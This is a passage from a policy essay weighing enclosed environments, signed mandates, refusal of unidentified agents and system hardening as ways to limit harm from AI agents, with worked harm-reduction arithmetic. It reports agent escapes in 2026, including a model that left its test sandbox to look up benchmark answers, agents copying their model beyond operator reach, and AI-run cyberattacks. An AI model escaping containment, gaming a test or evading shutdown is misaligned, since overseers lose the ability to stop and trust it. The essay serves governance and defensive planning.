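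Payment companies have started to build parts of this. Mastercard has designed tokens that make an agent's purchases traceable and show who authorized them. Visa has proposed a protocol for trusted agents that works with a payment standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

With such protocols, the dental practice would give its agent a signed mandate to buy gloves for up to $300 by Friday. The agent could present the mandate to any online seller that accepts the standard. The seller's software would check the signature and refuse an order for 400 boxes because it would exceed the spending limit. The practice could choose among thousands of sellers, and no operator could charge it a fee or turn its agent away to favor another.

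Protocols are weaker once an agent has started to do harm. The practice can withdraw the mandate, but this affects only websites that check it, and nobody can halt the agent everywhere. Protocols are also limited to rules that software can verify. Chaffer cites Bitcoin as a protocol that enforces rules without a central authority. This works because any participant can check whether a payment is valid, but the practice can't use software to check whether the gloves will tear.

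A protocol would not have settled the dispute over Comet either. Chaffer argues that the user's mandate should determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. Agents would have to identify themselves, as Amazon wants. But that would make them much easier to block, which is presumably one reason Perplexity chose not to identify its agent. Chaffer notes that an agent with perfect credentials and its user's full permission is still useless if the sites it needs refuse to deal with it. Open protocols would therefore need rules on fair access and someone to hear appeals, much as an enclosed environment would.

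The two approaches can work together. The glove market could accept open credentials at its gateway, so that a wholesaler with a good record elsewhere would not have to start again and could take its record with it if it left. For a $300 order, a signed mandate on the open web may be all the practice needs. But if an agent can spend $1 million or run code on a hospital's computers, somebody has to be able to stop it partway through.

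## Limiting harm from agents that stay outside

An operator can stop only the agents in its own environment. A thief who builds an agent to empty the dental practice's bank account won't apply to join the glove market, so the market's gateways and circuit breakers won't affect it. How much harm enclosure prevents depends heavily on which agents stay out.

### The argument for enclosure

The argument that enclosure limits harm has three premises:

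- An agent can do harm only if it has access to something, such as a computer, an account or a person who will read its messages.
- Agents inside an enclosure lack that access.
- The agents most likely to do harm will be inside.

If all three are true, enclosure prevents most of the harm that agents would otherwise do.

The premise about access is mostly right. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* relies on it in arguing that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the damage it can do. But the premise applies better to harmful acts than to preparation for them. An agent in a sealed environment could work out how to attack a bank, and a person could then carry out the plan. Some kinds of access are also very easy to get, since anyone can send an email, and a convincing lie can do harm even if only one person reads it.

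Enclosure limits an agent's access but doesn't remove it entirely. An agent with no access would be useless, and boundaries sometimes fail, as they did in the 2026 escapes. Still, an agent that can only place glove orders of up to $300 can do far less damage than one with the practice's card number. Where enclosed agents still have too much access, better engineering can reduce it.

The weakest premise is that the most harmful agents will be inside, because nothing the operator builds can make it true. Joining is mostly voluntary, and the conditions of entry, such as a verified identity, a deposit and a record of every action, are least attractive to people who plan to cheat. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes a similar point about agents in general, that poor reliability and a lack of recourse may put off legitimate users without much hindering a determined criminal. An enclosure could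 end up full of agents that belong to careful owners and would have done little harm anywhere.

This objection assumes that the danger comes mainly from bad intentions. But the worst known escapes of 2026 began at companies that had no wish to attack anyone, and the agents ran on some of the most capable models in the world. If capability matters more than intent, the most dangerous agents belong to a few companies that regulators can easily find. That makes the premise much stronger, but only until everyone else can get equally capable models.

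### Who stays outside

Criminals and hostile states have reason to avoid an environment that would identify them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber security services, lists several attacks in which AI did much of the work. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely. In August 2026, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in another Asian country. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that criminals use Claude and other advanced models to support cyberattacks and automate large-scale fraud. When a criminal uses a model on a company's servers, the company can at least close the account.

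Attackers don't necessarily use everything these models can do. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees good evidence that they use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. But as of September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, and suspected that attackers were still making enough money from flaws several years old.

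Other agents are outside because they run on downloadable models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Many people have good reasons to use such models. For example, a clinic might want an agent that never sends patients' records to another company. An enclosed environment could admit that agent, but nobody can require every copy of the model to join one.

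A third group of owners would be welcome inside but don't want to pay to enter. The glove wholesaler may decide that the tests, fees and deposit cost more than they are worth. These owners' agents mostly do harm by accident, as the AI Village's agents did when they sent unwanted emails.

Escaped agents are probably the rarest of the agents that stay outside, and they may be the most capable. Unlike most of the others, they have an operator that wants to stop them. OpenAI could end its agents' activity by shutting down the test runs on its own systems, but an agent that had copied its model to a stranger's computer would be much harder to stop. Escapes are not limited to closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a downloadable model from China, got out of a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking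 skills* (Constantin, 2026).

These groups overlap, since a criminal may well use a downloadable model, but separating them is still useful because they respond to different measures. For example, lower fees might attract the wholesaler but not a thief.

### How far downloadable models trail

Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so enclosing the closed ones would keep the most dangerous abilities inside for only about that long.

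Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between a publicly available closed model first matching an open-weight model's score on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best downloadable model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release matters most to someone designing an enclosure, because that is when an ability becomes available to everyone. Raschka found a release lag of roughly two to six months for several leading models. Developers may have had equally good models in private for longer.

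The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

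The models that anyone can download can improve greatly within a few months. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that K3 performed significantly below the best models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

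K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping its general programming skills. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the most extreme hacking abilities.

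| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made over K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. An attacker can download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model instead, so the benefit of one company's restraint depends on what its rivals release.

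Removing the material may still be one of the better safeguards for a model that nobody can recall. AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Teaching the model a skill it never learned is probably harder, though a well-funded attacker could try.

A government could ban the release of such models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban and decided against one. A ban wouldn't remove copies that people already have or bind developers in other countries. A ban would also take a tool from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

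Enclosing the most capable models therefore gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a chance for them to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If they don't use those months, enclosure will delay the harm but prevent little of it.

### How much an enclosure can prevent

Suppose enclosed agents do 80% of all agent activity but would cause 30% of the harm without an enclosure. Outside agents do the other 20% of the activity and cause 70% of the harm, so they are about nine times as harmful for the same amount of activity.

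If the agents inside an enclosure account for 80% of agent activity but only 30% of the harm, stopping 90% of the harm they cause cuts the total by 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. An operator could truthfully announce the 80% and 90% figures, and many people would expect a much larger benefit.

The reduction in harm is smaller if strict rules drive some owners away. If a quarter of the enclosed harm moves outside, the enclosure can act on only 22.5 of the original 30 points, and total harm falls by about 20%.

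Outsiders can also protect themselves by refusing to deal with agents that can't show who is responsible for them. If no harm moves outside and these refusals remove 40% of the outside harm, they cut overall harm by another 28 percentage points, bringing the total reduction to 55%.

| Case | Harm stopped inside | Harm stopped outside | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure alone | 27 | 0 | 27% |
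| A quarter of the enclosed harm moves outside | 20.25 | 0 | About 20% |
| Outsiders refuse unidentified agents, and no harm moves | 27 | 28 | 55% |
| Outsiders refuse unidentified agents, and a quarter moves | 20.25 | 31 | About 51% |

The last row shows that refusals also reduce the damage when owners leave, because fewer people are willing to deal with an agent that leaves to avoid the rules.

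In general, let *h* be the share of harm that enclosed agents would cause, *e* the share of it that the enclosure stops, *m* the share that moves outside, and *r* the share of outside harm that refusals remove. The total cut is

*eh*(1 − *m*) + *r*(1 − *h* + *hm*).

With these numbers and no movement, raising *r* from 40% to 50% would add 7 points, while raising *e* from 90% to 99% would add only 2.7 and could take years of engineering.

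The result depends most on *h*, which nobody has measured. If capability matters more than intent, enclosed agents might account for 60% of the potential harm, and enclosure alone would then cut the total by 54%. Depending on *h*, enclosure could be a modest help or the most important protection available. The calculation also treats harm as a single quantity, so it doesn't distinguish a thousand unwanted emails from one attack on a hospital.

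### Refusing agents that nobody has admitted

An enclosure can affect agents outside it if businesses refuse to deal with them. A bank could accept payment instructions only from agents that a licensed environment has admitted. A website could let any agent read its pages but require proof of admission to place an order. A cloud provider could ask for the same proof before renting computers to an agent.

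*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests a milder version, in which a certification system warns people and other agents about agents that lack certain safeguards. Web browsers already give a similar warning about sites that don't use HTTPS, the standard for encrypted connections. Visitors can ignore the warning, but a shop that loses customers because of it has a reason to adopt HTTPS.

Banks are the most promising place to start. They already have to verify their customers, so they can link an agent's payments to an account holder, whereas many websites know a user only by a pseudonym. A bank that must repay fraud victims also has good reason to be strict. But refusing payments from outside agents would do little to stop a spy who wants documents and never needs to make a payment.

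Cloud providers could make it harder to run the largest downloadable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has, so many users will rent machines. But a state can use its own machines, and criminals can steal access to someone else's. Smaller models need less hardware and cost so little to run that a provider is unlikely to notice a suspicious bill. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither got as far as the best closed models.

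Most of these refusals also fail if an agent can pass as a human, and mainly honest agents will identify themselves when a site asks. To achieve the 40% reduction in the example, banks and websites would have to recognize the agents behind half of the outside harm and prevent 80% of the harm those agents would have done. If they recognized the agents behind only a fifth of the outside harm, refusals would prevent 16% of it, and the total reduction would fall from 55% to about 38%.

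It is better for a site to ask for proof that a visitor is human only before a risky action than to ask every visitor. Confirming a $5,000 payment on a registered phone is a reasonable request, but few people would do it just to read a page. Testing everyone would take legitimate users' time and reduce their privacy, and some people would fail the test. It also wouldn't help when a person passes the test and then hands the session to an agent.

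Much of the burden of refusing outside agents would fall on legitimate ones. Suppose a website receives 10,000 requests a day from unidentified agents, and 100 of them are harmful. Refusing them all would also turn away 9,900 legitimate requests. Some might come from a researcher's data-gathering program, an assistant that reads pages to a blind person, or a small firm in a country with no licensed environment. If an average harmful request costs $50 and an average refusal costs a legitimate user $1, the refusals would cost legitimate users $9,900 to prevent $5,000 of harm. Refusing only orders and payments would spare most of these users while stopping much of the harm.

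Refusals also work only if many organizations take part. If nine shops refuse unidentified agents and a tenth accepts them, the tenth gains customers, and harmful agents can go there too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them. An early enclosure may therefore get little help from outsiders until a major bank or payment company takes part.

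The operator must also be able to withdraw an agent's admission. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends that authorization depend on an agent's behavior and circumstances, because both can change. Banks and websites should therefore check whether an agent's admission is still valid each time it tries to do something important. Otherwise, an agent that escapes could keep using the approval it received earlier.

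Almeida and colleagues argue that people too often propose governing agents through identity, registration and licensing systems, which add automated controls and leave less room for human judgment. The concern is reasonable here, because a bank's software could refuse the dental practice's payment over an expired certificate, with nobody at the bank able to explain why. Anyone who refuses agents automatically should give the agents' owners a way to reach a person.

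### Drawing owners in

Owners who stay out to save money may join if membership is worth more than it costs. An environment can offer them verified customers, cheaper insurance and quick settlement of disputes. A bank could also charge the environment's members lower fees.

Suppose joining the glove market costs the wholesaler $2,000 a year and saves it $2 an order through less fraud and cheaper payments. The wholesaler breaks even at 1,000 orders a year. A seller with 200 orders a year would lose $1,600 by joining, so it would stay out. The operator could charge small sellers less, perhaps with a deposit that depends on the total value of their open orders.

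Making entry easier by relaxing the checks is riskier. In the earlier example, suppose easier entry brings in owners who account for another 3% of total harm, but the share of enclosed harm that the operator stops falls from 90% to 80%. Enclosure then cuts total harm by 0.8 × 33%, or 26.4%, slightly less than before. If easier entry raised the enclosed share to 40%, the cut would be 32%, and the change would be worthwhile. An operator that reports only its number of new members could miss this difference.

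These benefits will not make criminals honest, and may attract some who want to abuse them. The more services an admitted agent can use, the more criminals will pay for a stolen admission. Banks and websites that trust admitted agents may also check them less carefully. An environment that attracts agents with these benefits therefore needs stronger internal checks.

### Hardening everything else

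Hardening means making ordinary systems more difficult to attack or misuse, for example by fixing known flaws, replacing weak passwords and confirming large payments. Defenders don't need to know whether the attacker is an agent, which model it uses or who sent it, so hardening works against both humans and agents that pass as humans.

Much of this hardening is routine. If Sanabria is right that attackers still profit from years-old flaws, installing existing updates would block a good deal of crime. Hardening also prevents accidents. A simple check in the booking system would have stopped the agent that canceled a stranger's gym reservation.

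But fixing a flaw can briefly make it more dangerous. Developers of public software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model. For each of six releases, the model produced a working attack from published fixes that users had not yet received, at a cost of roughly $1,000. The test was controlled, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Reducing the delay is harder for a hospital, which may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

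Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who fix them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October." The Wall Street Journal reported that cyber incident responders were under strain. Lambert interprets this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are trying to repair the internet. That may be right, but systems remain vulnerable to a disclosed flaw until someone installs the fix.

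Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Each may be right about a different kind of organization. A large technology company can quickly reuse what it learns from one attack, but a dental practice probably has no one assigned to read about attacks.

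### Where to spend the money

Suppose agents would cause $100 million of harm a year, and a government has $15 million to spend. An enclosure would use the whole budget and prevent $27 million of harm, as in the earlier calculation. The government could instead spend the money helping hospitals, small businesses and volunteer software developers harden their systems. Suppose this cuts the harm from every agent by 25%. It would then prevent $25 million of harm.

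These results are close enough that a small change in the assumptions reverses them. Enclosure prevents more harm than hardening only if enclosed agents would cause more than about 28% of the total. If a quarter of that harm moves outside, the threshold rises to 37%. A government that believes criminals cause most of the harm should favor hardening, while one more worried about powerful models escaping from their developers should favor enclosure.

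With $30 million, the government could fund both hardening and the enclosure. Hardening would reduce the harm to $75 million, and the enclosure would prevent 27% of the remainder. Together they would prevent about $45 million in harm, less than the $52 million sum of their separate benefits, because either measure alone would stop some of the same attacks.

The glove market can charge its members because they get something in return, such as verified buyers, but hardening often benefits people who pay nothing. A volunteer who repairs widely used free software may protect thousands of businesses and receive no money from any of them. That is a good reason to use public funds mainly for hardening and let commercial environments cover most of their own costs.

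The most capable developers' test environments deserve to be inspected first, because a failure there could release abilities that nobody outside yet has. These developers can pay for the enclosures. They could also use the months before similar models become downloadable to search for flaws in widely used software, and give its maintainers enough money and staff to deliver the fixes.
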